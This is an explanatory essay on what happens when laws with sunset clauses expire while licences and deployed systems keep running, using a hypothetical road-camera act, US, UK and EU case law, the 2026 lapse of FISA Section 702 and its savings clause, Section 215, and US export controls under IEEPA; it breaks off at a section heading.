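# When Legal Mandates Expire but Deployed Systems and Authorizations Keep Running

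## Mandates, authorizations and deployed systems: what ends when a law ends

Some laws include a sunset clause, which the official notes to Britain's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* define as a provision under which the legislation ceases to have effect at a particular point in time. A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to assess by a certain date how well the law works, and the law stays in force unless someone then changes it.

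Legislatures set expiry dates for emergency powers, experiments, and rules that may become outdated. In Australia, many legislative instruments (rules that ministers and agencies make under an act) end automatically ten years after registration, on a 1 April or 1 October. To avoid a gap in the law, an agency must make and register a replacement before that day (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Instructor Guidance Note*, 2025).

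By the time a law expires, an agency may have granted licences under it that have years left to run, and the companies that hold them may have installed machines that keep working until somebody switches them off. Governments have faced this problem with surveillance orders, medicines and export licences, and would face it again with any AI model they licensed under a temporary law.

### Three layers

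Most confusion about expired laws comes from using one word, "expired", for three different things.

The *mandate* is the legal act that gives an authority its power or permits a practice, such as a statute, an emergency declaration or a temporary exemption. An *authorization* is a specific permission that an authority grants under a mandate, such as a court certification, a licence, a product approval or a certificate of conformity. The *deployed system* is the technology in use, which can run with or without an authorization.

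Suppose a country passes a Road Camera Act, which lets a regulator license private cameras that read number plates. The act takes effect on 1 March 2024, and its sunset clause ends it at midnight on 28 February 2027. On 1 December 2026, the regulator grants a toll company a two-year licence, valid until 30 November 2028. The company installs forty cameras on its gantries, and they keep running until a crew turns them off on 15 June 2029.

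The mandate ends in February 2027, the authorization (on its face) in November 2028 and the deployed system in June 2029. If the licence lawfully survives the act, the twenty-one months between the first two dates are the *tail*, the time between the end of a mandate and the last day on which activity it permitted may lawfully continue. The cameras then run for another six and a half months without a licence. The *lapse*, the period after a mandate has ended and before anything replaces it, began on 1 March 2027 and continues until the legislature passes a new act, which it may never do.

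The mandate, the licence and the deployed system can end in different orders. The regulator might revoke the licence in January 2027 while the act is still in force, or the company might go bankrupt and leave cameras that no longer work under a valid licence. It is more awkward when the mandate ends first, because the licence and the regulator's power to supervise it then both rest on a law that is no longer in force. In principle, the licence could remain valid after the regulator has lost the power to revoke it.

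### How each layer ends

A mandate can end by sunset, which requires no further action. Under the EU's drafting manual, EUR-Lex's *Joint Practical Guide*, legislators should expressly repeal obsolete acts but need not repeal an act whose stated period has run out. That period normally ends at midnight on the last day. A sunset can also end one power in an act without affecting the rest. Under a 2023 act, British ministers had a power to reform the laws that the UK inherited from the EU. The government's list of those laws had 6,925 entries. Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers* gave the power's last day as 23 June 2026. After that date the laws remain in place, but many changes to them need a new act of Parliament.

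The second way a law ends is repeal, when the legislature passes a later act to revoke it. If the repeal comes with a replacement, section 17 of Britain's *Interpretation Act 1978* keeps the old provisions in force until the new ones start. A sunset has no such protection, so a late replacement leaves a gap.

A court can also annul a mandate by finding the act unlawful and setting it aside. Annulment generally applies to the past as well as the future, so it can cast doubt on what an authority did while the act was thought valid. Finally, a mandate can end when an official terminates a declaration. Some statutes are permanent but grant powers only during a declared emergency or similar situation. The US emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 products depended on such a declaration.

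An authorization can end because it reaches its own expiry date, the authority revokes it, or its parent mandate ends. The law is difficult in the third case.

In *Aerolineas Argentinas v. US* (1996), a US appeals court, the Federal Circuit, ruled on whether regulations and agreements could keep a repealed duty in force. Until 1986 American law made airlines take custody of passengers who arrived without entry papers. Congress then repealed that provision and gave the job, with a fund to pay for it, to the immigration service. The service kept ordering airlines to detain stowaways, as well as passengers who had arrived in transit without a visa and then claimed asylum. It relied on a 1989 regulation and a standard agreement that the airlines had signed. The court held that regulations based on a repealed statute "automatically lose their vitality" and that a form agreement could not replace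 the repealed provision.

That is strong language, but the regulation imposed a burden, and a newer statute weighed against it. The decision does not address the harder problem of a licence that benefits its holder and was issued under a mandate that merely expired.

A deployed system ends when somebody turns it off or it breaks. Legal events change only whether running it is lawful.

### The American default

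Some statutes set an end date without saying what happens afterward. The oldest part of American law on this question concerns the courts. In 1845, John McNulty sued four men in the Territory of Wisconsin over an Illinois judgment. He lost, lost again in the territory's supreme court in July 1847, and took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court that November. The case was still pending when Wisconsin became a state on 29 May 1848.

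In *McNulty v. Batty* (1850), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it could no longer hear McNulty's case, which came from the courts of a former U.S. territory. The Court's power to review the territory's judgments came from laws about the territory's courts. Those laws had ended with the territory, so McNulty's writ "fell with the abrogation of the statute", as Justice Nelson wrote. Congress had arranged for pending federal cases to move to a new federal district court, but had made no arrangement for a case like this one.

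*McNulty* concerned the end of a whole government rather than a sunset, and the court had a second reason to stop, since no court remained to carry out its order. Later judges have still taken the broad rule from it. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), which did concern an expired statute, the D.C. Circuit cited *McNulty* for the "ordinary rule" that a court's jurisdiction ceases when the statute that conferred it expires.

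The effect of a law's expiry on a pending case depends on what the court thinks has expired. In 1844 Congress revived an old act on Spanish, French and British land grants "for the term of five years, and no longer". A district judge confirmed one family's claim to a large tract in Mississippi on 12 November 1847, and the United States appealed the same day. The five years ran out on 17 June 1849, before the Supreme Court had dealt with the appeal, and the family moved to dismiss it. In *The United States v. Boisdore's Heirs* (1850), Chief Justice Taney agreed with the family that a pending appeal would lapse if the law had expired. But he held that the law had not expired as regards appeals, and would stay in force until the court had disposed of every appeal properly brought. He reasoned that the original act set deadlines for claimants but no general limit on its own duration. The Attorney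 General had warned that on the other reading the government could lose millions by a decree that nobody could correct, and this probably influenced the court.

Congress has since softened the default with the general savings statute, 1 U.S.C. § 109, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), which has similar rules for repeal and for the expiry of a temporary statute. Expiry does not extinguish any "penalty, forfeiture, or liability incurred under such statute" unless the temporary statute expressly provides otherwise. The expired statute is treated as still in force only to sustain a proper action or prosecution to enforce that penalty, forfeiture or liability.

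The second half matters because a claimant needs a court that can enforce the debt. A shipping company had a claim against the United States over the sinking of the *Dona Aurora* in December 1942, and in 1947 Congress repealed the War Risk Insurance Act on which the claim rested. The government argued that the debt might survive but the district court's power to hear the claim did not. In *De La Rama S.S. Co. v. United States* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Section 109 had saved "the statute itself" as well as the liability.

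The next year the same court applied § 109 to a law that had expired on a set date. During the Korean War Congress let the President freeze wages, and an aircraft company allegedly broke the wage ceilings in 1951. The wage provisions ended on 30 April 1953, along with "all authority conferred thereunder", except that the agency could stay in existence for up to six months to wind up its affairs. The company argued that nobody now had authority to rule on old violations. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Allen v. Grand Cent. Aircraft Co* (1954), reasoning that § 109 is meant to stop the end of a temporary statute from cutting off enforcement against earlier breaches. The old liabilities survived, but the officials pursuing them could also rely on some law still in force, because the President had by then moved enforcement to a different office under provisions of the same act that ran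 until 1955.

The D.C. Circuit read § 109 as preserving only liability incurred while the law was in effect, so the section does not cover a breach committed even one day after the law ended.

Section 109 does not preserve a licence either, because a licence is not a penalty, forfeiture or liability. Nor does the section let an agency grant, renew, amend or revoke a licence after the act's end date. If the Road Camera Act were American, the regulator could still collect a fine in 2028 for something the toll company did in January 2027, but it could not use the act to revoke the licence over something the company did in 2028. Section 109 does not settle whether the company can still rely on the licence.

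Drafters can write a *savings clause* into a law to keep authorizations, proceedings or liabilities created under it in force after it ends. One such clause lets US surveillance orders under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act continue after the statute expires. A savings clause is one kind of *transition provision*, which is any rule on how existing activity moves from an old law to a new one, or to no law.

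### Britain and the EU

British law preserves more by default when a law expires. Section 16 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* treats the expiry of a temporary enactment as if an act had repealed it, and a repeal does not normally affect "any right, privilege, obligation or liability acquired, accrued or incurred". Investigations and legal proceedings about those rights and liabilities can also continue.

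A licence holder would rely on the words "right" and "privilege". In a British court, the toll company could argue that its two-year licence was a privilege it had acquired under the act, an argument unavailable under § 109. It might still lose, because the British section does not apply where "the contrary intention appears". That test is looser than the American requirement of express words, and a judge could well think that a sunset on camera licensing shows an intention to get rid of the cameras.

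The EU has no general interpretation act of this kind. It relies on drafting, and the *Joint Practical Guide* requires precise terms for transitional provisions, particularly those on existing situations. Where the legislation doesn't settle a question, the courts apply general principles, and two sets of steel cartel cases show how these work in practice. Both arose from the European Coal and Steel Community Treaty, which expired on 23 July 2002.

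On 17 December 2002, the European Commission fined Italian makers of reinforcing bars more than €85 million for a price-fixing arrangement that had run from 1989 to 2000. It based the decision solely on an article of a treaty that had expired five months earlier. The Court of First Instance (2007) annulled every fine, holding that the provision that empowers an institution to act must be in force when the institution acts.

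The Commission had more success against two other steel companies. In late 2006 it fined ArcelorMittal Luxembourg €10 million and ThyssenKrupp €3.17 million, again for conduct that predated the treaty's end. This time it based its power to fine on a regulation under the EC Treaty, which was still in force, and used the coal and steel treaty only to decide whether the conduct had been illegal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the Commission's decisions fining ArcelorMittal Luxembourg* (2011) reports the judges' reasoning that the old rules had been clear at the time and that a careful company could not have counted on a change of treaty to escape all penalties.

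In the EU, an expired law can still be used to judge conduct from when it was in force, but the power to enforce it must come from a law currently in force. The American statute instead treats the old law as still in force for the purpose of enforcement, so an American court might well have let the first set of fines stand.

### Three questions for any expired law

When somebody reports that a law has expired and the activity is continuing, three questions usually get to the bottom of it.

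1. *What exactly ended?* It may be a whole statute, a single power inside it, or a declaration that switched the power on. The landowners in *Boisdore's Heirs* lost their motion on this question alone.
2. *What still permits the activity?* The answer should be a provision that somebody can point to. For the toll company it would have to be a savings clause, a different statute, or a court's view that the licence stands by itself. "The cameras are still running" is not an answer.
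3. *Who can stop it, and when?* After 28 February 2027 the camera regulator may have no power left to use. The legislature could pass a new act, a driver could perhaps sue, and the company could always unplug the cameras. If none of them moves and the licence holds, the real end date is 30 November 2028, which a regulator chose and the legislature never voted on.

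## Savings clauses: US surveillance orders that outlast their statute

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired on 12 June 2026. The surveillance it permitted lawfully continued the next day because Congress had written a savings clause for that situation in 2008. The clause is unusually complete, and few others have so much depending on them.

### From certification to target

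Under the ordinary FISA procedure, in Title I of the 1978 act, officials apply for an order against one target at a time from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret. They must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the line or account they want to watch. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 as part of a new Title VII, doesn't require an individual order for each target. It lets agencies collect, through American companies, the messages of foreigners they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The Section 702 procedure has five steps. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, describes the first four.

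1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a *certification*. It contains their procedures for choosing targets, for limiting what the agencies keep and share about Americans, and for searching what they have collected.
2. The court reviews the certification. It either orders the government to fix the faults or approves it.
3. With that approval, the two officials authorize collection for up to one year.
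4. They send *directives* to phone, email and cloud companies, which must then help.
5. Analysts pick the targets, by phone number or email address, under the approved procedures. They do not go back to the court for each one.

The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an account from the anoni.net community. The statute uses the word "authorization" only for the officials' decision in step 3, but the court's order and the directives are also authorizations, and Title VII is their mandate.

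When an American emails a target, the government collects that email too, and the FBI can search the stored messages for information about Americans without a warrant. It ran 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The oldest dispute in the renewal debate is whether these searches should require a warrant, and it has repeatedly delayed renewal bills.

### Section 404, clause by clause

The *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008) contains both the sunset and the savings clause. Section 403 repeals Title VII on a set date, "except as provided in section 404", which sets out the transition procedures. Section 404(a) covered the move from a temporary law, the Protect America Act of 2007, to Section 702. Section 404(b), the part that matters in 2026, covers the end of Title VII itself.

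Its first paragraph, the savings clause proper, keeps every order, authorization or directive issued under Title VII in effect until its own expiry date. Alone, that paragraph would have left a court order in force with no law governing it, like the toll company's licence after the Road Camera Act ended.

The second paragraph avoids that by keeping Title VII in force for each surviving document until the document expires or, if later, until a court enters final judgment in any litigation about it. Since June, Title VII has therefore been repealed except as it applies to permissions that already existed. Its limits also still apply, so analysts may not target Americans and must follow the procedures that the court approved. The court keeps its oversight role as well.

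The reference to litigation avoids the result in *McNulty v. Batty*, so a provider's lawsuit cannot end midway because the law needed to decide it has expired. But the lawsuit does not extend the surveillance, because the directive still ends on its own date even if the case continues for years.

A provider that discloses customers' messages without a legal basis can be sued under federal privacy law, so Section 702 shields companies that comply with a directive. Paragraph (3) continues that shield for any directive issued under the section. It also preserves the court's jurisdiction over directives, so a company can still challenge one, the government can still ask the court to compel compliance, and the court can hold a company that disobeys in contempt. A further provision keeps in force the rules on how the government may use the collected information in legal proceedings.

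The fourth paragraph requires reports to Congress to continue until the Attorney General certifies to four committees that there will be no further collection under Title VII and that the government has reported on everything it already collected. Because the paragraph sets no end date, the duty to report could last well beyond the final order.

This is far more than American law provides by default, because the general savings statute would not have preserved a court order that permits future surveillance.

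### A tail of 278 days

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it twice, the second time to 12 June. The House passed a three-year renewal in April, which stalled in the Senate. The bill then lost most of its Democratic support because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political loyalist, as acting Director of National Intelligence. On 11 June the House voted down another short extension, with nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed, as Roll Call reported in *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The House had no further vote planned until 23 June, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), a notice from EPIC, a privacy group that opposed a renewal without reforms.

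The court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from a law and policy institute that also wants a warrant requirement. The order is classified. In April the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days, but by early December it had not done so. Outsiders therefore have to calculate when the authorization ends. The year runs from the day the order took effect, so if that was later than 17 March, the authorization lasts a little longer.

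On the reported dates, the order outlasts the statute by 278 days, from 12 June 2026 to 17 March 2027. Those are the days left in the order's 365-day term when the statute ended, 87 days in, and not a period that legislators chose.

The same calculation gives very different results for other dates. In 2024 Title VII was due to expire on 19 April, and news outlets reported that the court had approved a new certification on 5 April. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) that collection could therefore continue for a year from that approval, whatever happened to the statute. Congress enacted a two-year renewal on 20 April, so the extra time made no difference.

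| Statute's end date | Latest court approval | Days already used | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 (then renewed) | 5 April 2024 | 14 | 351 days |
| 20 April 2026 (then postponed) | 17 March 2026 | 34 | 331 days |
| 12 June 2026 (law ended) | 17 March 2026 | 87 | 278 days |
| 12 June 2026, had the court approved a new certification the day before | 11 June 2026 | 1 | 364 days |
| 12 June 2026, had the last approval been a year old | 12 June 2025 | 365 | none |

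As the table shows, the two extensions in spring 2026 gave the government 53 more days of Section 702 but cut 53 days from the time surveillance could continue after the statute expired. The government has a good deal of control over how long that time is, because officials decide when to send the court a new certification. The expiration date a legislature sets is therefore the earliest that surveillance could end, and the latest is about a year after that.

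The clause gives less time to other orders under Title VII. Besides Section 702, the title contained sections that required a court order before the government could target an American abroad. These orders last 90 days, and Michael Mukasey, Attorney General in 2008, and Jamil Jaffer pointed out in Roll Call's *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (2026) that the government cannot renew them after the lapse. Any that were in force on 12 June had run out by 10 September at the latest. Mukasey and Jaffer expected officials to return to the system before 2008, in which the Attorney General could approve such surveillance without a judge. If they are right, the savings clause preserved the power to watch foreigners for nine months but a court's protection for Americans abroad for at most three. The drafters presumably did not intend this difference, which arises because the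 clause lets each authorization run until its own expiry date.

### Restoration, and what happens without it

Supporters of the programme want to restore Section 702 through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. The House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Neither vote was about surveillance, but in November Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described the plan to attach a renewal to the bill before the newly elected Congress takes over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) also quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who wants to act now because he says next year's renewal would produce "a very different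 702".

Opponents share this forecast but draw the opposite conclusion. Advocacy groups asked Congress on 12 November to keep Section 702 out of must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's longest-standing critic in the Senate, told Sledge that reform had never felt so close (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The President is a further obstacle, because he said in June that he would not approve a FISA renewal unless Congress also passed his voter identification bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and the law was still lapsed in early December.

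If nobody acts by 17 March, collection under Section 702 has to stop. The government would then generally need an individual order under Title I for each target, with a sworn statement of facts and a finding of probable cause. The Attorney General can approve some surveillance without a court for up to a year, but mainly on channels that only foreign powers use. Several hundred thousand targets probably could not go through that procedure. In early June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies list the targets they might lose, look for other ways to reach them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

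### The Yahoo case

One court has ruled on whether a surveillance directive survives its statute. The Protect America Act, a stopgap that preceded Section 702, took effect on 5 August 2007 and expired in February 2008, while Congress was still arguing over its replacement. Its savings clause provided that authorizations, and the directives issued under them, "shall remain in effect until their expiration", and that the act's provisions would continue to govern the collection.

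Yahoo had refused to obey the government's directives by November 2007, while the act was still in force, and the government went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that month. The Brennan Center mistakenly places the refusal during the lapse. The act expired before the case was decided, so the judge faced a question close to the one in *McNulty*, whether the court still had jurisdiction over a motion to compel when the law behind it was no longer in force.

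The court read the savings clause as preserving both the directives and its own jurisdiction over them, including the power to enforce them, and in April 2008 it ordered Yahoo to comply. The government then pressed for fines of at least $250,000 a day, and Yahoo gave in. The court's review panel upheld the ruling in August 2008 but did not discuss whether the clause had preserved the court's jurisdiction.

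Congress had meanwhile closed the gap in the text. Section 404(a) of the new act expressly preserved the court's jurisdiction over old directives and the immunity of companies that obeyed them, and both provisions took effect as if enacted on 5 August 2007. Section 404(b) included similar protections for when Title VII expired.

Sources disagree about how much the 2008 decision settles. The Brennan Center considers the question tested and resolved, while Roll Call reported in July 2026 that the theory behind the current surveillance "has yet to be tested in court". Roll Call is right that nobody has litigated section 404(b), and the 2008 decision came from the lower of two specialist courts, interpreting another statute. But that decision lends some support to the Brennan Center's view, because the clause the court interpreted was shorter and vaguer than section 404(b) on exactly the points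 that Yahoo could dispute. A company that lost under the Protect America Act's wording would have a harder time under section 404(b).

### "Going dark"

Before the June vote, supporters of renewal warned that surveillance would "go dark" when the law expired. Speaker Mike Johnson had said that roughly 65 percent of the President's daily security briefing depended on the authority. The Brennan Center called the warning a myth, and it had the stronger legal argument. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, later softened the claim to "sort of dark, it's not really dark".

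Mukasey and Jaffer make a better case for worrying. They concede that the existing certifications remain in effect, but fear that providers might not obey court orders promptly. Some might refuse to add new targets or might stop cooperating altogether. The government would probably win in court, but that could take months, while a plot might unfold in days. Both say they saw providers cut back their cooperation and resist new requests in 2008, when the companies became unsure of their legal position.

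The text gives companies an incentive to comply. The shield against lawsuits continues for every surviving directive, so a company that complies takes on little legal risk, while one that refuses faces contempt and heavy fines. The Brennan Center argues that no sensible company lawyer would choose refusal. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that advocates on all sides of the surveillance debate expected provider challenges to ultimately fail.

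The two sides differ mainly over how long a government win would take. Mukasey and Jaffer accept that the government would probably win eventually, while the Brennan Center thinks the win would be almost immediate because the law is already clear. The Yahoo litigation took about five months from the government's motion to the order, which supports Mukasey and Jaffer's view, but most of that time was spent on constitutional objections that the court rejected. A second company raising the same objections ought to lose faster.

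Their memory of 2008 also needs some discounting. In the week after the Protect America Act expired, Mukasey and the intelligence director told Congress that companies had held back, but within about a day they announced that the companies had agreed to cooperate for the time being. The savings clause of that period also did not explicitly mention immunity, so a nervous company lawyer had better reason to hesitate then than one would now.

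Events since June fit the Brennan Center's prediction. Roll Call found that collection was still running a month into the lapse and that legislators were moving on to other business. Sledge described the same situation in November. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, because the court works in secret and a refusal might not become public. When the review panel released its 2008 opinion the following January, it blacked out the company's name, and outsiders learned only in 2013 that it was Yahoo.

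### What section 404 leaves open

The clause deals well with a surveillance programme that continues unchanged. But programmes change, and its wording does not clearly answer the questions that several ordinary changes raise.

The most important question is whether the government can add new targets after the statute expires. Suppose an analyst identifies a new suspect in October 2026 and wants that person's email. The certification covers kinds of intelligence and procedures, not named individuals, so adding an address uses a permission that already exists. A provider could argue that the clause saves only existing surveillance and that choosing a new target is a fresh use of a repealed power. That argument seems weak, because Title VII still applies to the whole authorization. Still, companies reportedly resisted new requests in 2008, and the clause could have addressed them in half a sentence.

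The question is harder for a company with no earlier directives, such as a messaging service that receives its first in August 2026. The heading of the clause's first paragraph refers to orders in effect on the repeal date, and the Congressional Research Service describes the clause as covering documents "issued and in effect" when Title VII ended. A directive written two months later would be neither. The government would answer that Title VII still applies to the surviving authorization and includes the power to send directives. It could add that the immunity provision covers "any directive" and sets no cut-off date. Both readings are reasonable, and this company would have a much better case than Yahoo had.

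While Title VII was in force, officials could amend a certification or its procedures at any time, subject to the court's review. Some of that power must survive the law's expiry, or the court could not make the government correct faults it finds while a certification is still running. But an amendment that added a whole new category of intelligence would look like a new authorization under an expired law. Section 404 does not define when a correction becomes a new authorization.

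Officials might also try to renew an authorization before the statute expires. Under Title VII, if the government applies to replace a certification that is about to run out, the old authorization stays in effect until the court decides. The government might file in February 2027 and rely on that rule to carry the old authorization past 17 March. This is at least arguable, since Paragraph (2) keeps Title VII applicable to the old authorization. The argument should probably fail, because the replacement would itself need a mandate and there is none. Congress also wrote an express rule for this purpose in section 404(a), which let authorizations under the Protect America Act continue while the court considered a certification under the new Section 702. Section 404(b) has no equivalent, since it provides for expiry with no replacement law.

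The last gap concerns the years of messages that the agencies will still hold on 18 March 2027. Section 404 preserves the rules on using this information in legal proceedings, with no end date. But the special limits on FBI searches are in Section 702 itself, which stops applying to an authorization once that authorization has expired and any litigation about it is over. The court-approved procedures will probably still bind the agencies for data gathered under them. It would be better if the clause provided for this, because the warrant dispute is about searches of stored messages.

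### The telephone-records programme in 2015

Congress faced the problem of stored data and nearly every other problem in this area when a different surveillance power expired. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the same court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the court used it to order phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their call records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public found out in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

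On 7 May 2015, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection of call records. The government had argued that all call records were relevant because some might turn out to be useful. The judges thought this made the word "relevant" meaningless. But they did not order the programme to stop, because the section was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating what to do.

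Congress missed the deadline, and Section 215 lapsed at the start of 1 June 2015. The court's latest order for bulk records expired that same day, so a savings clause like section 404 would have extended collection by only a few hours. The NSA shut the programme down on the evening of 31 May.

One day later, on 2 June, the USA FREEDOM Act became law. It banned bulk collection and replaced it with a system in which the phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those linked to particular numbers. Congress delayed the ban for 180 days, until 29 November, to give the agency and the companies time to build that system. Until then, the government could still seek orders under the old version of the law.

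But it was unclear whether the old version was still available, because when Section 215 lapsed, the statute went back to its much narrower wording of October 2001. A day later, the new act replaced the date "June 1, 2015" in the sunset clause with "December 15, 2019". Read literally, that change might have come too late to prevent the lapse. The surveillance court held that Congress had plainly meant to bring the expired provision back.

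Bulk collection resumed on 29 June, when Judge Michael Mosman approved a new order during the 180-day transition. Second Circuit decisions did not bind the surveillance court, and Mosman thought *Clapper* was wrong anyway. He also reasoned that Congress had known how the surveillance court interpreted Section 215 and had chosen to leave it in place for the transition. Phone companies were therefore sending records in bulk again within a month of the statute's lapse, even though an appeals court had found the programme unlawful and Congress had passed a ban.

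The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had brought *Clapper*, asked the Second Circuit to stop the collection. The court refused on 29 October and accepted that Congress was entitled to choose an orderly end to the programme. Collection stopped late on 28 November.

The 180-day transition period had a great advantage over section 404 because anyone could tell when it would end, without relying on a court order or a secret document. It also let the government make new orders during the period, so the programme could keep working without doubt about new companies or renewals. Critics could object that it prolonged something unlawful for five months, which was true if *Clapper* was right.

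The NSA still had up to five years' worth of records. From 29 November 2015 its analysts could no longer search them for intelligence, but technical staff kept access until 29 February 2016 to check the new system's results against the old ones. After that, the agency kept the records only because people who objected to their collection had sued over the programme, and it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. It committed to deleting them once the courts released it from that duty.

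### A savings clause with no date

In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting the call records it had obtained under the replacement system since 2015, because technical faults had given it some records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system soon afterward. Section 215, which the FBI also used to obtain ordinary records such as hotel or car rental bills, got one more short extension and lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate each passed a renewal that spring but never agreed on a common text.

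This time the savings clause came from the 2005 act renewing the PATRIOT Act. It works quite differently from section 404. The expired provisions continue in effect for any "particular foreign intelligence investigation" that began before the sunset, and for any particular offence or potential offence that began or occurred before then.

Unlike Section 404, which preserves permissions already granted, the Section 215 clause preserves the power to grant new ones in a class of cases. If the FBI opened an investigation into a foreign spy in January 2020, it can ask the court in 2027 for a new order under the broad wording that lapsed in 2020, addressed to a company that nobody had thought of when the investigation began. If it opened the same investigation in April 2020, it has only the narrow 2001 wording, which covers a few kinds of business such as carriers, hotels, storage facilities and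 car rental firms.

Such a rule makes sense because investigators would not lose a tool halfway through a case, and a suspect would gain nothing by waiting for a sunset. A date-based clause would have been little use for Section 215, where many orders are for a single handover of records rather than continuing for a year.

Investigations have no fixed length. A case about one person may close in months, but the FBI also investigates whole organizations, and an investigation of al-Qaeda or a foreign intelligence service could stay open for decades. The word "particular" should rule out the loosest uses, such as treating all counterterrorism as one investigation. The surveillance court decides how much the word excludes, usually after hearing only from the government.

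Anyone who knows the approval date can work out that Section 702 collection should end on 17 March 2027. Section 215 collection can continue until the FBI closes the last investigation it opened before 15 March 2020, and the FBI decides when to close an investigation. The public cannot work out when that will be, because the opening dates and current status of the relevant cases are secret.

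## Substitute authority: US export controls after their statute lapsed

The executive order that Senators Cotton and Grassley wanted as a backup for Section 702 has a precedent in export controls. For most of the years between 1994 and 2018, the statute that let the United States restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad had expired. Exporters still needed licences, and the Commerce Department still granted them, because successive presidents kept the whole system in force under a different law.

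A law used in this way is a *substitute authority*. It does more than a savings clause because it lets officials keep granting new permissions. Under section 404, by contrast, surveillance stops when the last surviving permission expires. But Congress wrote the substitute for another purpose, and it had no equivalent for several parts of the export system.

### A deliberately temporary law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Manufacturers needed a Commerce Department licence to export them, and the department set out the details in its Export Administration Regulations.

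According to Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Congress began putting end dates on export controls after the Second World War. Legislators were dismantling wartime powers but kept this one for a while, mainly to stop foreign buyers from pushing up prices at home. The Cold War gave the controls a new purpose in 1949, and Congress kept renewing them for a few years at a time. In the late 1970s it began to miss its deadlines. An earlier version of the act lapsed in 1976, and President Ford kept the controls going under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917.

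The next year Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate or prohibit exports in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The administration also wanted Congress to make the export act permanent, but a House committee refused because it thought such important legislation "should be periodically reviewed". The committee noted in the same report that if the export act lapsed, the President could declare an emergency over the lapse and use IEEPA to continue the regulations. Both passages appear in the D.C. Circuit's *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), where the judges had to decide what legal force the expired export act still had.

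Presidents did what the committee had described. By 2003 the 1979 Act had lapsed six times, for periods of five days to six years, and each time the President promptly declared an emergency and extended the controls by executive order. The six-year lapse began on 20 August 1994. In November 2000 Congress changed the act's expiry date from 20 August 1994 to 20 August 2001, which formally removed the lapse and gave the act nine more months. The act then expired again, and Congress never renewed it.

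| Period | Legal basis of the export controls |
|---|---|
| 1979 to August 1994 | The 1979 Act, with several gaps that presidents filled by order |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | IEEPA (Congress later backdated the 1979 Act to cover this period) |
| November 2000 to August 2001 | The revived 1979 Act |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | IEEPA |
| Since August 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act, which has no end date |

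### Executive Order 13222

President George W. Bush signed the replacement, *Executive Order 13222* (2001), three days before the act expired. Its mechanism has four parts.

1. *The emergency.* Bush found that unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology, "in light of the expiration" of the act, was an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy and the economy. That finding unlocked IEEPA.
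2. *The act's provisions.* Officials were to carry these out under the order, "to the extent permitted by law".
3. *The licences.* All regulations, orders and licences stayed in force "as if issued or taken pursuant to this order" until the Secretary of Commerce amended or revoked them.
4. *The start.* The order took effect at midnight between 20 and 21 August, so the system never spent a day without a legal basis.

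The words "as if issued" gave every existing licence a new legal mandate. If Commerce had granted a two-year licence in July 2001 for the sale of machine tools to a factory in India, the exporter would still have held it in September with the same end date, and Commerce could still have revoked it. Unlike the road camera regulator, Commerce could also keep granting new licences while the emergency lasted.

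An emergency is also temporary, and under the National Emergencies Act it ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice continuing it. Bush (2002), in *Continuation of Emergency Regarding Export Control Regulations*, first continued the emergency on 14 August 2002, on the grounds that Congress had not renewed the Export Administration Act. The sitting President has done the same each August since. Only Congress could extend the act, but the President can extend the emergency alone with a notice of a few sentences.

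### Fines, agents and appeals

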